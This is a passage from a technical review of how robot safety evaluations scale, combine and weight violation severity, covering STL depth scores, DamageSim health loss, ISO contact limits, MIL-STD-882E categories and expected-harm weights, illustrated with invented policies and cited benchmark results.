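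The tilt rule may have a less obvious problem. It applies only while the robot carries the object, and STL scores "if carrying, then tilt below 15°" as the larger of the negated margin for "carrying" and the margin for tilt. Yes-or-no signals have margins of 0.5 or −0.5. When a robot carries a cup at 25°, the two values are −0.5 and −10, so the score is −0.5. On a scale of 15°, that gives a depth of 0.03 instead of 0.67. The published figures are consistent with this explanation. Raising the tilt limit from 20° to 30° made another 2.9% of RoboCasa-365 episodes safe. Each of those episodes should have had a depth of at least 0.33 under the original 15° limit, so VSI should have fallen by about 0.01 or more, but raising the limit from 15° to 30° lowered it by only 0.001. If this is the cause, tilt barely affects the VSI because the formula compares degrees with a yes-or-no signal.

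Depth scores also need calibrated measurements. When Fan and colleagues tested a low-cost real arm in 40 rollouts, they judged violations from video and reported only yes-or-no outcomes, because video doesn't give a reliable measure of violation depth.

### Severe anchors as weights

Fan and colleagues explicitly reject reading equal scores on the common range from 0 to 1 as equal harm. Each of their anchors marks the point at which a violation clearly exceeds what its rule is meant to catch, and that point has a different basis for each rule. Under their scores, pushing a salt shaker 8 mm is twice as deep a violation as hitting a cupboard with 260 N. This ratio reasonably describes how far each measurement went past its limit, but few people would accept it as a comparison of damage.

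The scale does the work of a severity weight. If $x_k$ is the excess for hazard $k$ and $\Delta_k$ is the distance from its threshold to its anchor, then below the cap

$$\sum_k d_k = \sum_k \frac{x_k}{\Delta_k},$$

so each unit of excess has a weight of $1/\Delta_k$. Halving $\Delta_k$ doubles the weight. With the VSI's anchors, 1 mm of displacement past the limit counts as much as 40 N of excess force, 3° of excess tilt or 17.4 N·m of excess torque. These are exchange rates, even though nobody set them by comparing the hazards. Taking the maximum instead of the sum doesn't remove them, because they still determine which violation is the largest. The anchor also does something that a plain weight doesn't, since it fixes the point beyond which further excess costs nothing.

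Policies A, B and C illustrate the effect. Suppose the evaluator sets the severe anchors at 0.10 rad past the soft limit (the hard stop), 100 mm inside a forbidden zone and 400 N of contact force, with a force threshold of 200 N. The 0.02 rad overshoots then have a depth of 0.2, and the 30 mm zone entries and 260 N collisions each have a depth of 0.3. The next table sums the peak depths of all events over 100 episodes, first with these anchors and then with the collision anchor raised to 800 N, which reduces the depth of each collision to 0.1.

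| Collision anchor | A | B | C | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 N | 8.9 | 2.9 | 3.4 | B |
| 800 N | 8.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 | C |

The robots' behaviour is the same in both rows. B and C swap places when the anchor is about 477 N, so choosing 450 N or 500 N as the severe level changes which policy looks safest. Both values are plausible in the abstract, and the scaling procedure gives no reason to choose one over the other.

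SafeVLA-Bench shows how hard it can be to justify such numbers. Fan and colleagues tried adding a rule to limit the twisting load that contact puts on any part of the robot. The rule took a few dozen lines of code, and rescoring 600 stored episodes took 1.3 seconds. It caught violations in 4.0% to 6.5% of episodes, many of which the other rules had missed. But they had borrowed its threshold of 87 N·m from the limit for single joints and could not justify using it for a whole body part, so they left the rule out of the safety score. This was a stricter standard than they applied to their severe anchors, several of which they set by doubling the threshold, with little other justification.

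### Maximum, sum and mean

Once every violation has a depth, the evaluator still has to combine depths within an episode and across episodes. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) reports a total, a largest and an average-violation robustness value side by side for policies in a racing game and in mobile robot navigation. These values can favour different policies. The next table applies several rules for combining depths to the invented data. It uses the original 400 N anchor and assumes that each event stays at its peak depth for its whole duration.

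| Way of combining | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest depth in any episode | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Tie |
| Largest depth per episode, averaged over episodes | 0.089 | 0.029 | 0.034 | B |
| Sum over all steps | 83.3 | 49.6 | 10.4 | C |
| Mean over steps in violation | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.27 | A |

A does best on the mean depth over steps in violation because it spends 400 steps at a depth of only 0.2. This mean reflects how deep a typical violation is but not how many there are, so a policy could improve it by adding more shallow violations. That makes it a poor measure of overall safety.

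The maximum does not account for repetition, so an episode with ten 260 N blows scores 0.3, the same as an episode with one. It also leaves out every hazard except the worst. Mehdipour and colleagues make the same criticism of traditional robustness, which depends only on the most critical point. Still, the maximum suits brief impacts, and it prevents double counting when one blow breaks two force rules.

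A sum over steps includes every violation, but a long shallow one can cost as much as a short deep one. Ten steps at a depth of 0.1 and one step at a depth of 1 both add 1. Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, use a sum of this type for 66 simulated robot tasks. For each hazard $k$ they calculate a signed margin $q_k$ and add a soft threshold $\epsilon_k$, so that cost begins before the robot breaks the rule:

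$$c_k(s_t) = g_k\big(\max(0, \epsilon_k - q_k(s_t))\big), \qquad CC = \sum_t \sum_k w_k c_k(s_t).$$

Here $g_k$ is a function that increases with depth, $w_k$ is a severity weight and $CC$ is the cumulative cost. If an arm must stay at least 3 cm from a hot pan and the soft threshold adds 2 cm, an arm 4 cm from the pan already has a cost. The sum therefore includes close approaches as well as violations.

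Because $CC$ doesn't distinguish a brief spike from long exposure, Lyu and colleagues also count the steps on which the margin is below the soft threshold. In one episode, a robot lifted a pot successfully but spent about 60% of the time too close to or beyond a spatial boundary, 40% too close to a heat source and 5% near its force limit. It crossed only the spatial boundary. These shares add up to 105%, but the robot was in at least one warning or violation region for only 62% of the episode, so the risks overlapped heavily.

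The paper gives no values for the weights, the functions $g_k$ or the soft thresholds, so costs are hard to compare across hazards. ACT, the weakest of the four policies with full results, had a cumulative cost of 0.54 on tasks with heat hazards and 0.29 on tasks with rules about the order of actions. That gap could partly reflect the weights. ACT's safe completion rates are stronger evidence that the heat tasks were harder, because they do not depend on the weights. It safely completed only 12% of the heat tasks, compared with 27% of the ordering tasks.

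Mehdipour and colleagues use averages instead. They first scale every signal to the range from −1 to 1. If a robot breaks any of $m$ rules joined by "and", their score is

$$\eta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \min(0, \eta_i),$$

where $\eta_i$ is the score for rule $i$. They average over time steps in the same way. If the robot keeps every rule, they use a geometric mean, which gives credit for keeping all the margins large. One violation is enough to make the result negative, so the verdict is still correct.

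The size of the result, however, depends on how many rules the evaluator includes. A single violation with a score of −0.3 gives −0.15 when averaged over two rules and about −0.04 over eight. A one-step blow of the same depth in a 200-step episode gives −0.0015 when averaged over time. Mehdipour and colleagues designed the score partly for choosing robot motions, where it helps to reward satisfying more rules for more of the time. An evaluator looking for rare, hard impacts needs a score that isn't diluted by the rules satisfied and the time spent without a violation.

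A smooth approximation to the maximum, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_i e^{\beta d_i}$, lies between these approaches, because repeated large depths raise it above the maximum. It approaches the maximum as $\beta$ grows, but at small values of $\beta$ it can be misleadingly high. With $\beta = 10$ and eight rules that the robot follows perfectly, it gives 0.21 instead of 0, so an evaluator has to correct for the number of rules.

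### Scaling by a budget

Another way to remove units is to divide each cumulative cost by its own budget. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, did this to compare training methods on tasks with several constraints. With $c_i$ as the cumulative cost for constraint $i$ and $\epsilon_i$ as its limit, they reported

$$\text{cost-N} = \max_i \frac{c_i}{\epsilon_i}.$$

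A policy meets all its budgets when this figure is at most 1. The underlying costs were three yes-or-no indicators, one for crossing a boundary or colliding, one for moving too fast and one for moving too slowly, so the formula scaled how often violations happened, not how deep they were. An evaluator could apply the same formula to summed depths.

A budget acts as a weight, just as a severe anchor does. Suppose the three invented policies have budgets of 2 steps of overshoot, 1 step of zone entry and 0.05 steps of collision per episode. Policy A averages 4 steps of overshoot, twice the budget, so its cost-N is 2.0. B scores 1.5 because of its zone entries, and C scores 1.6 because of its collisions. All three fail, and B comes closest to passing. Doubling the collision budget to 0.1 lowers C's score to 0.8 and makes C the only policy that passes.

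A budget is easier to discuss than an anchor, though, because it is the amount of violation the evaluator will tolerate. Its main weakness is with hazards that should never occur, since a budget of zero makes the ratio undefined and a tiny budget lets one chance event determine the whole score. Taking the maximum also hides which constraint produced the score. In one of Yao and colleagues' tasks, where a ball had to follow a circular path under all three constraints, one training method had a cost-N of 3.66, which doesn't by itself show whether the ball was too fast, too slow or out of bounds.

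### Scaling a joint overshoot

SafeVLA-Bench has no rule for joint position, so an evaluator who wants to include joint-limit overshoot has to find a scale elsewhere. Three obvious candidates are the joint's range of motion, the distance from the soft limit to the hard stop, and the torque on the joint.

Dividing by the range of motion is simple and works for any robot with published joint limits, but it gives almost every overshoot a tiny score. For a joint with a range of 5 rad, an overshoot of 0.02 rad scores 0.004, and driving the joint 0.10 rad into its hard stop scores only 0.02. The same 0.02 rad overshoot would score 0.01 on a joint with a range of 2 rad, although a wider range doesn't make an overshoot any safer.

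Dividing the overshoot by the distance from the soft limit to the hard stop gives the score a physical meaning, since a depth of 1 is the hard stop itself. The invented policies use this scale, so 0.02 rad out of 0.10 rad gives 0.2. If another joint had its hard stop only 0.03 rad past the soft limit, the same overshoot would score 0.67, which correctly reflects how little room is left. The result still depends on where the soft limit is set. Moving that limit back by 0.05 rad turns the overshoot into 0.07 rad out of 0.15 rad and raises its depth from 0.2 to 0.47, with the joint in the same position. The scale also ignores speed, so a joint that reaches its stop slowly scores the same as one that hits it fast.

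Torque is closer to the load that can damage a motor or gearbox, but it doesn't measure overshoot. A joint can drift past its soft limit under very little torque, and it can carry a dangerous load well within its range. The torque limit also has to fit the joint. Fan and colleagues apply a single cap of 87 N·m, the limit for the first four joints of the Franka arm, to the highest torque on any joint. They acknowledge that this is lenient for the wrist joints, whose limit is 12 N·m. A wrist torque of 60 N·m would have a depth of zero under their rule, but a depth of 1 with a threshold of 12 N·m and an anchor of 24 N·m. No policy exceeded the 87 N·m cap in any of the 22,500 episodes, so the torque rule had no effect on the benchmark's safety scores.

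The distance to the hard stop is the best of the three scales for overshoot, provided the evaluator reports the soft limit with the score. Torque works better as a separate rule with a limit for each joint.

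## Estimating the harm behind each violation

Equal scaled depths don't mean equal harm. To compare violations by harm, an evaluator has to estimate how much each one damages the robot or its surroundings, whether it injures anyone, and what the damage or injury costs. The evaluator can then derive severity weights from these estimates instead of picking them, although several of the estimates will be guesses.

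### Damage as lost health

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, estimated damage directly for simulated household robots. Their software, DamageSim, gives the robot and every tracked object a health score that starts at 100 and falls towards 0. An object can have several links, which are rigid parts such as the body and door of a microwave. At each physics step, DamageSim calculates mechanical damage to a link as follows:

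1. It reads every contact force on the link and the link's acceleration.
2. It splits each force into a part along the direction of acceleration and a part across it, then adds up the magnitudes of each kind to get $F_\parallel$ and $F_\perp$.
3. It combines the two sums into a load, $\alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp$.
4. It subtracts a threshold $E$ from the load and multiplies any excess by a damage rate $\Lambda$:

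$$d = \Lambda \max(\alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp - E,\ 0).$$

5. It subtracts $d$ from the link's health and takes the lowest health of any link as the health of the whole object.

The split is meant to distinguish blows from squeezing. A force along the link's acceleration changes its motion, as in a drop or a knock, while a force perpendicular to that acceleration mostly presses or stretches the link. Balaji and colleagues give the example of a paper cup, which crumples when squeezed but usually survives a fall. Adding the forces' magnitudes also matters, because when two fingers press on a glass from opposite sides, their forces almost cancel in the net force.

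The method is less clear for objects at rest, whose acceleration is close to zero and has no reliable direction, so numerical noise could determine the estimated harm. Suppose two fingers each press a wineglass with 10 N. With the published settings for a wineglass ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$, $E = 15$ N, $\Lambda = 100$), the load is 20 N and destroys the glass in one step if the acceleration lines up with the squeeze. If the acceleration is at right angles to the squeeze, the load is 10 N and the glass is unharmed.

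Heat and liquid damage follow the same pattern of a threshold and a rate. The robot loses one point per step for each degree above 40, and a laptop loses five points per step for each liquid particle touching it beyond the first 20. DamageSim calculates both kinds of damage only in OmniGibson, one of its two simulators, because the other, RoboCasa, doesn't supply the necessary readings.

### Parameters set by hand

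Users set the four mechanical parameters for each object by hand. The next table applies the published values to a force of 260 N lasting one physics step, first entirely along the acceleration and then entirely across it.

| Object | Health lost, force along acceleration | Health lost, force across acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Wineglass | 100 | 100 |
| Coffee cup | 100 | 0 |
| Object with default settings | 23 | 23 |
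| Box of crackers | 0 | 8 |
| Robot | 0 | 38 |

A single force limit would treat all ten cases alike, so the damage model adds useful information. Its accuracy depends on the settings. Balaji and colleagues advise users to start from the values for a similar object and adjust them, which they say doesn't require much expertise. They hope language models will eventually automate the task. They also acknowledge that the formulas only approximate processes such as fracture.

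Some settings make health almost binary. A wineglass is intact at a load of 15 N and destroyed at 16 N. The formula also has no term for the length of a physics step. A steady 260 N across the robot's acceleration destroys it in three steps, so halving the step length would halve the time to destruction unless the user also halved the damage rate.

Health measures how intact an object is on a common scale, but it doesn't account for how much the object matters. Balaji and colleagues show how to use total health loss as the cost in a constrained Markov decision process, with a budget in health points. A crushed egg and a ruined laptop each add 100 points to that total. If an egg costs $0.30 and a laptop $900, a point of laptop health is worth 3,000 times as much as a point of egg health. An evaluator who wants the total to represent the value lost has to weight each object's health loss by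 its price.

### GR00T's results

Balaji and colleagues tested GR00T, a VLA policy from NVIDIA, on eight tasks without training it further. The last column gives the average health of the environment over the runs.

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attach a camera to a tripod | 8% | 4% | 71.25 |
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% | 33.55 |
| Pick up a scrubber | 28% | 8% | 85 |
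| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% | 8 |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% | 50.73 |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% | 41.48 |
| Move an item from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% | 29.28 |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% | 0.2192 |

On average, GR00T completed 60% of its runs but only 11% without damage. Another VLA policy, π0, completed 17.5% of its runs on the four RoboCasa tasks (the last four in the table), and none of them safely.

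The stove task's average health, 0.2192, must be on a different scale from the others, because the 8% of runs without damage would alone bring the average to at least 8 out of 100. It is probably a fraction, equivalent to about 22. The percentages are all multiples of 4, which fits 25 episodes per task better than the 30 that the paper reports. Neither problem changes the main finding, because the gap between completion and safe completion is very large on most tasks.

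A safe-completion rate counts a failed run that causes extensive damage the same as one in which the robot never moves. In the task of moving an item to the microwave, every successful run was free of damage, but average health was only 29, so the damage must have happened in the failed runs.

The paper's definition of safe completion also varies, though both versions turn health back into a yes-or-no result. For GR00T, any damage event disqualifies a run. For policies trained on human demonstrations, Balaji and colleagues required the task to succeed and every object's health to stay above 95. A run that scratches a table and lowers its health to 97 therefore fails the first rule but can pass the second. One policy wiped a countertop successfully in every run, but only 35% of its runs were safe under the second rule.

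The best evidence that DamageSim tracks real damage comes from a test on a Franka arm. Balaji and colleagues trained one policy on demonstrations from people who couldn't see the health scores. They trained another on a larger set, after removing every episode in which any object's health fell below 95. The policies then shelved a cereal box and poured water in 20 real trials each. The first behaved unsafely in 75% of trials and the second in 15%, with similar completion rates of 70% and 75%. Avoiding simulated damage therefore seems to prevent real accidents such as toppled bottles and spills onto a laptop. But the researchers judged real safety by observation, so the test doesn't show that losing 40 health points is twice as bad as losing 20, as any sum of health losses assumes.

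### Force and pressure limits for people

DamageSim's health scores cover objects and the robot, not people. For contact with people, a common reference is ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with workers. It sets limits on contact force and pressure for different regions of the body. ISO (2025) has since moved most of the specification's requirements into the second edition of ISO 10218-2, the safety standard for industrial robot applications. The contact limits are now in an informative annex, so they are guidance and not binding.

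The EU listed the new edition as a harmonised standard on 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. Manufacturers who follow it are therefore presumed to meet the EU safety requirements it covers.

The limits apply to the load on the body where the robot touches it. They differ between quasi-static contact, which clamps a body part, and transient contact, which pushes a body part that is free to move away. As IBF Solutions explains, force limits usually matter for broad contact, such as with a padded arm, while pressure limits matter for sharp edges. A force of 100 N over 2,000 mm² produces 0.05 N/mm², but the same force on 100 mm² produces 1 N/mm². A log that records force without contact area can't be used to check whether the robot stayed within a pressure limit.

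These limits are thresholds, so they don't give the probability of injury at a particular force. An evaluator who wants to assign a severity weight to a blow to a person also needs injury data.

Fan and colleagues describe their 200 N limit for contact with furniture as a simulator proxy for ISO/TS 15066. It is a proxy because the original limits concern human bodies and the simulated scenes contain no people. A cupboard may withstand far more than 200 N, while DamageSim's wineglass breaks at 16 N. Fan and colleagues use an alternative 50 N limit for fragile objects only to check how sensitive their results are.

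Their severe anchor of 400 N departs further from the specification. In ISO/TS 15066, the acceptable load for transient contact is twice the acceptable load for quasi-static contact. Fan and colleagues instead use the factor of two to separate a slight violation from a severe one. If 200 N were a limit for clamping, a brief push of just under 400 N would still be acceptable under the specification, yet it would get nearly the maximum depth score. This matters for their LIBERO data, where the excessive forces typically lasted a single control step and so look more like pushes or knocks than clamping.

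The limits in ISO 10218-2 were also written for workplaces, where the people near the robot are working adults. The standard's catalogue entry excludes household consumer products and service robots that the public can access (ISO, 2025). Limits for factory staff may therefore be too high for a kitchen robot that works near a child. Harm also depends on more than force. ISO contrasts a small but harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues.

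### Severity categories and the price of injury

System-safety engineers often sort injuries and financial losses into the same categories. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) has four.

| Category | Injury or illness | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or harm that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
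| Marginal | At least one lost work day | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | No lost work day | Under $100,000 |

Meeting one criterion is enough, and each category also has an environmental criterion. These categories remain in use, and a supplement that the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued in May still refers to MIL-STD-882E. Slides published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, describe a 2024 review that found 62 gaps in the standard and discussed a possible successor.

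The categories put a death and a $10 million loss in the same class without giving an exchange rate between them. They also class both one death and ten deaths as catastrophic. The low end of the scale is too coarse for most robot-arm tests, since a worn gearbox, a broken cup and a bruise would usually all be negligible. The standard's definition of monetary loss includes the cost of personal injury, along with repairs, clean-up and fines, so an injury can affect a category both directly and through its cost.

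A numerical scale makes the trade-offs explicit. In *Construction Safety Risk Modeling and Simulation*, Tixier, Hallowell and Rajagopalan (2016) scored injuries on building sites at 12 for pain, 48 for first aid, 192 for medical treatment or lost work time, 1,024 for permanent disablement and 26,214 for death. On this scale, about 546 first-aid injuries count as much as one death. Tixier and colleagues use the resulting risk values only to compare situations and say the values have no absolute meaning.

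Any such price assumes that some number of smaller harms is as bad as one injury. If an injury costs 10,000 and a step of joint wear costs 1, then a policy that prevents one injury but causes 10,001 more steps of wear counts as less safe. Adding prices also assumes that two injuries are exactly twice as bad as one. The result also depends on whose costs the evaluator includes. A price based on medical bills and lost wages omits pain, and it is lower for a low-paid worker than for a well-paid worker with the same injury.

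### Realised harm and risk

A robot that enters an empty keep-out zone harms nobody. An evaluator that counts only realised harm therefore assigns the entry zero cost, however deep or long it was, while one that counts risk assigns it a positive cost because someone might have been there. MIL-STD-882E makes the same distinction, defining a mishap as an event that causes harm, a hazard as a condition that could lead to a mishap, and risk as the combination of a possible mishap's severity and probability.

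The two approaches can give very different estimates, as the construction study shows. Tixier and colleagues used 814 injury reports, each rated for both its actual outcome and the worst outcome that a small change in time or position could have produced. In one report, a hammer fell from two levels above a welder and scratched his arm. The actual injury needed only first aid, but the worst plausible outcome was permanent disablement, because the hammer could have hit his head. The relative risk of machinery, adjusted for how often workers encountered it, was 67 based on actual outcomes and 3,159 based on worst outcomes.

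The worst-case score can be far higher than the expected score, though. Suppose one such hammer in a hundred would disable the worker and the rest would only scratch him. The expected score is 0.99 × 48 + 0.01 × 1,024, or about 58, which is much closer to the actual score of 48 than to the worst-case score of 1,024. If a disabling injury were more likely, the expected score would be higher, so an evaluator who wants to measure risk has to estimate probabilities.

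Realised harm is easier to defend because it is recorded in the log. But it rewards luck, and in a simulator without people it gives every keep-out-zone entry a cost of zero, so a policy that reaches into an empty walkway a hundred times would score the same as one that never does. For a robot that will later work near people, risk is the better measure, even though the test rollouts can't provide all the probabilities needed to estimate it.

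### Deriving weights from expected harm

To price a violation by risk, the evaluator multiplies the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. For one control step of violation $k$, with possible outcomes $j$, the weight is

$$w_k = \sum_j P(j \mid k)\, H_j,$$

where $H_j$ is the harm of outcome $j$. The values below are invented to show the calculation for policies A, B and C. The wear from one step of joint-limit overshoot is the unit, so its weight is 1. One step of collision with an object costs 100, and an injury to a person costs 10,000.

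A step inside a keep-out zone has no direct cost, so its weight comes entirely from the chance of injuring someone. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a person is present, and a 5% chance per step that the robot touches a person who is. If every contact causes an injury, the weight is

$$0.01 \times 0.05 \times 10{,}000 = 5.$$

If a person is present only 0.2% of the time, the weight for zone entry falls to 1. The weights for overshoot, zone entry and collision are therefore 1:5:100 in the busier place and 1:1:100 in the quieter one. This difference changes which of the three policies looks safest, even though the robot behaves identically in both places. Such weights depend on where the robot will work, so an evaluator should report them with the assumed chance that a person is present.

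Assuming that every contact injures someone is pessimistic. If only one in ten does, the zone weights fall to 0.5 and 0.1. The 1% figure also has to be the chance that someone is present when the robot enters the zone, not the average over the day. Even in the same room, that chance would be very different for a policy that waits for people to leave than for one that follows a moving hand into the zone.

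The contact probability also needs a clear time unit. Policy B's zone entries last 30 steps, so at a weight of 5 per step, each entry has a summed cost of 150. But if a person is there throughout, the chance of at least one contact in 30 independent steps is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or about 79%. If the person can be injured only once, the expected harm is about 79, roughly half the summed cost. For policy A's five-step entries, the summed cost is 25 and the expected harm is about 23. Summing over steps therefore overstates the harm of long entries much more than that of short ones. If the 5% chance applied to a whole entry instead of a step, every entry would have a cost of 5, whatever its length.

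The collision weight is also based on an unstated assumption that the robot hits an object. Hitting a person should be weighted as an injury, and hitting a wineglass probably shouldn't have the same weight as hitting a cupboard. The evaluator can weight these cases separately if the log identifies what the robot hit.

### Wear, other people's harm and simulated forces

Counting every step of overshoot equally ignores how wear builds up. Policy A's 400 steps of overshoot count as 400 whether they happen on one arm or on many. On a single arm, the last of those steps might do more damage than the first, because the gearbox is already worn. DamageSim accumulates damage within an episode, but health starts each episode at 100, so 40 small overshoots spread over 40 episodes would never show up as a badly worn joint. In DamageSim, loads below the threshold also do no damage however often they recur,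 although repeated small loads can eventually crack metal parts.

A total also doesn't show who suffers the harm. The robot's owner pays for a worn joint, while an injury may happen to a visitor who gains nothing from the robot. In a single sum, savings on repairs can offset extra risk to that visitor. Under MIL-STD-882E, a user representative must formally agree before the responsible authority accepts a serious or high risk. Except when a system is entering service, the representative comes from the command or agency responsible for the people, equipment and environment exposed. A cost formula has no such step, but the evaluator can at least report separate subtotals for harm to people and to property.

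Errors in the simulated forces affect all these estimates. The smoothing of brief impacts that Fan and colleagues describe matters more in a damage model with steep rates, where an error of 1 N can change whether a wineglass counts as broken. A simulator can also record a force that the policy didn't cause. In 12 of Fan and colleagues' 22,500 episodes, all with the same starting arrangement, the contact force was already above 200 N in the first recorded frame. An automatic harm estimate would blame the policy for damage in those episodes before it had moved the arm. Checking the first frame of each rollout would catch this error, but errors in later impacts are harder to find without calibrated force measurements from a real robot.

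## Setting severity weights by judgement

Few evaluators have the injury and damage data needed to derive weights from expected harm, so most choose the weights by judgement. The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate between hazards. If one step of collision has weight $w_c$ and one step of joint-limit overshoot has weight $w_o$, then $w_c/w_o$ steps of overshoot count as much as one step of collision. Many published weights imply strange exchange rates, often because their designers chose them to make a robot move well rather than to compare harms.

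### Weights that steer a robot

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated Franka arm to reach a goal beyond two pillars whose size and exact position the policy couldn't observe. The reward subtracts 0.2 for each step that the tip of the arm spends inside a pillar and 0.05 for every step, wherever the arm is. The penalty for one step of collision therefore equals the penalty for four steps of time. The simulated pillars aren't solid, so the arm can pass through them, and it gets a higher reward for spending two steps inside a pillar than for taking a detour of more than eight extra steps.

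The four-to-one rate covers only those two terms, however. The reward also subtracts the distance to the goal in metres at every step, so an arm 15 cm from the goal loses 0.20 in total for each step of delay, the same as the penalty for one step of collision. Hao's full reward also has a penalty for coming within 8 cm of a pillar, which reaches 1.5 inside the pillar. The total penalty for a step inside is then at least 1.7, or 34 times the basic step penalty. Finding the real exchange rate requires adding up every term that the event changes.

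Raising the collision penalty didn't reliably make the arm keep a greater distance from obstacles. Hao trained policies on pillars of 3 cm radius without the proximity penalty, and their average minimum clearance was 9.6 mm with a collision penalty of 0.2, 9.9 mm with 5, and 17.3 mm with 10. With the proximity penalty and a collision penalty of 0.2, it was 47.9 mm. On pillars of 5.5 cm radius, the policies with collision penalties of 5 and 10 reached the goal without a collision in 8.8% and 18.0% of runs, compared with 89.4% for those with the proximity penalty. Like the indicator costs that He and colleagues studied, a collision penalty of any size provides no signal before contact. Hao scored the trained policies by their rate of safe successes, which doesn't use any of the reward's coefficients.

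Planners, which search for a low-cost motion before the arm moves, can have far more extreme weights. *OmniGuide* (Song, Le et al., 2026) compares its method for steering VLA policies with a planner that corrects the motion a policy proposes. This planner had a weight of 10 million for collision, 100 for staying close to the proposed motion, and the software's default of 0.1 for joint position and velocity limits. Read as severity weights, these numbers make a collision 100 million times as important as a joint-limit violation, which hardly anyone would defend as a comparison of harm.

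The terms also have different units. The planner measures deviation from the proposed motion in squared joint angles and calculates the collision cost from distances. If that cost is a penetration depth in metres, 1 mm of penetration has a weighted cost of 10,000 and a deviation of 0.1 rad in one joint has a weighted cost of 1. The first is 10,000 times the second, although the ratio of the weights is 100,000.

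Song and colleagues set the collision weight in their own method to 0.05 for picking and placing objects and 0.3 for turning a sink spout. Hitting the furniture is surely not six times as bad when the robot is turning a spout as when it is picking and placing objects. They measured safety separately, as the share of episodes in which the robot did not hit fixed furniture.

In *Reactive Motion Generation With Particle-Based Perception in Dynamic Environments*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend larger planner weights for whatever matters more in the task. Their planner has one weight for both obstacle collisions and self-collision, and another for joint limits. Because of the shared weight, 1 cm of overlap between two parts of the arm gets the same penalty as coming 1 cm inside the safety radius around an obstacle, even if the arm touches nothing. The ratio of the collision weight to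 the joint-limit weight is in radians per metre, so measuring joint angles in degrees would change its value.

A steering weight has to prevent violations without stopping the robot from doing the task, while a scoring weight has to express how bad a recorded violation was. An evaluator who reuses a training cost as the score also gives an advantage to any policy trained on that cost.

### A failure predictor with costs of 1, 5 and 25

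Ferzana (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, used the same costs for training and scoring. The task was to predict from recent sensor and motion data whether a wheeled robot would fail in the next five seconds. Straying more than 3 m from the straight line to the goal costs 1, coming within 0.8 m of an obstacle costs 5, and a collision costs 25. Ferzana describes the ratio as a reasonable engineering judgement.

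In training, an example with cost $c$ is weighted $1 + 2c$, which gives 1 for no failure, 3 for a path deviation, 11 for a near-miss and 51 for a collision. One collision therefore counts as much as 17 path deviations in training, but 25 in the score for missed failures. The next table shows the results for logistic regression, the simplest of the four types of predictor. Recall is the share of dangerous time windows that the predictor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe windows that it flags.

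| Test | Training weights | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-misses, main simulation | Balanced classes, no severity | 0.851 | 0.143 |
| | Fixed severity | 0.985 | 0.333 |
| | Severity adjusted for conditions | 0.998 | 0.499 |
| Collisions, separate simulation | Balanced classes, no severity | 0.850 | 0.235 |
| | Fixed severity | 0.966 | 0.413 |
| | Severity adjusted for conditions | 0.984 | 0.799 |

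The main simulation had no collisions in 2,000 runs, so the collision cost of 25 had no effect on it. Ferzana then weakened the robot's obstacle avoidance and ran another 600 episodes, 108 of which ended in a collision. The adjusted weights, which rise with speed, closeness to obstacles and sensor uncertainty, detected slightly more collisions than the fixed weights but flagged four in five safe windows. Ferzana considers the fixed weights more practical for most uses.

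Most of the extra recall from adjusting the weights came from raising more alarms. When Ferzana set both versions to a false-positive rate of about 0.333 in the main simulation, their recalls were 0.984 and 0.986. A milder cost ratio of 1:2:5 still gave a recall of 0.960, so the benefit of severity weighting doesn't depend on the exact ratio.

Whether that benefit is worth having depends on how bad a false alarm is, which the 1:5:25 scale doesn't include. Ferzana tested the predictors on 30,000 of about 271,000 safe windows. If that sample is representative, moving from balanced to fixed weights would add about 1,500 detected near-miss windows and about 51,000 false alarms in the full data, or roughly 33 false alarms for each extra near-miss window.

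### Weighted cost in ForesightSafety-VLA

Lyu and colleagues include severity weights in the score. Their cumulative cost, $CC$, sums $w_k\, g_k(\epsilon_k - q_k)$ over every step and hazard where the signed margin $q_k$ is below the soft threshold $\epsilon_k$. Margins between 0 and $\epsilon_k$ form a warning band, and a negative margin is a violation.

The exchange rate between hazards depends on each hazard's weight $w_k$, warning band width $\epsilon_k$ and shaping function $g_k$. At the point of violation, where $q_k = 0$, hazard $k$ adds $w_k\, g_k(\epsilon_k)$ to the cost per step. Suppose two hazards have equal weights and $g_k(x) = x$, with warning bands of 20 N for force and 0.02 m for a boundary. Reaching the force limit then adds 1,000 times as much as reaching the boundary. The paper doesn't give its weights, bands or shaping functions, so readers can't work out how many boundary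 violations count as much as one excessive force.

Lyu and colleagues also report a safety-adjusted success rate (SASR), which is the average credit per episode. An episode earns nothing unless the robot completes the task without a violation. A safe success that lasts $T$ steps and has a cumulative cost of $C$ earns

$$e^{-\lambda C/T},$$

so the credit shrinks as the average cost per step rises. With $\lambda = 1$, the value they use, a safe success with a cost of 0.2 per step earns 0.82. Doubling every severity weight would reduce that to 0.67. It would leave the ranking by $CC$ unchanged, but it could change the ranking by SASR.

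| Measure | OpenVLA-oft | RDT | DP | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Unsafe success | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Safe failure | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Unsafe failure | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| $CC$ | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SASR | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

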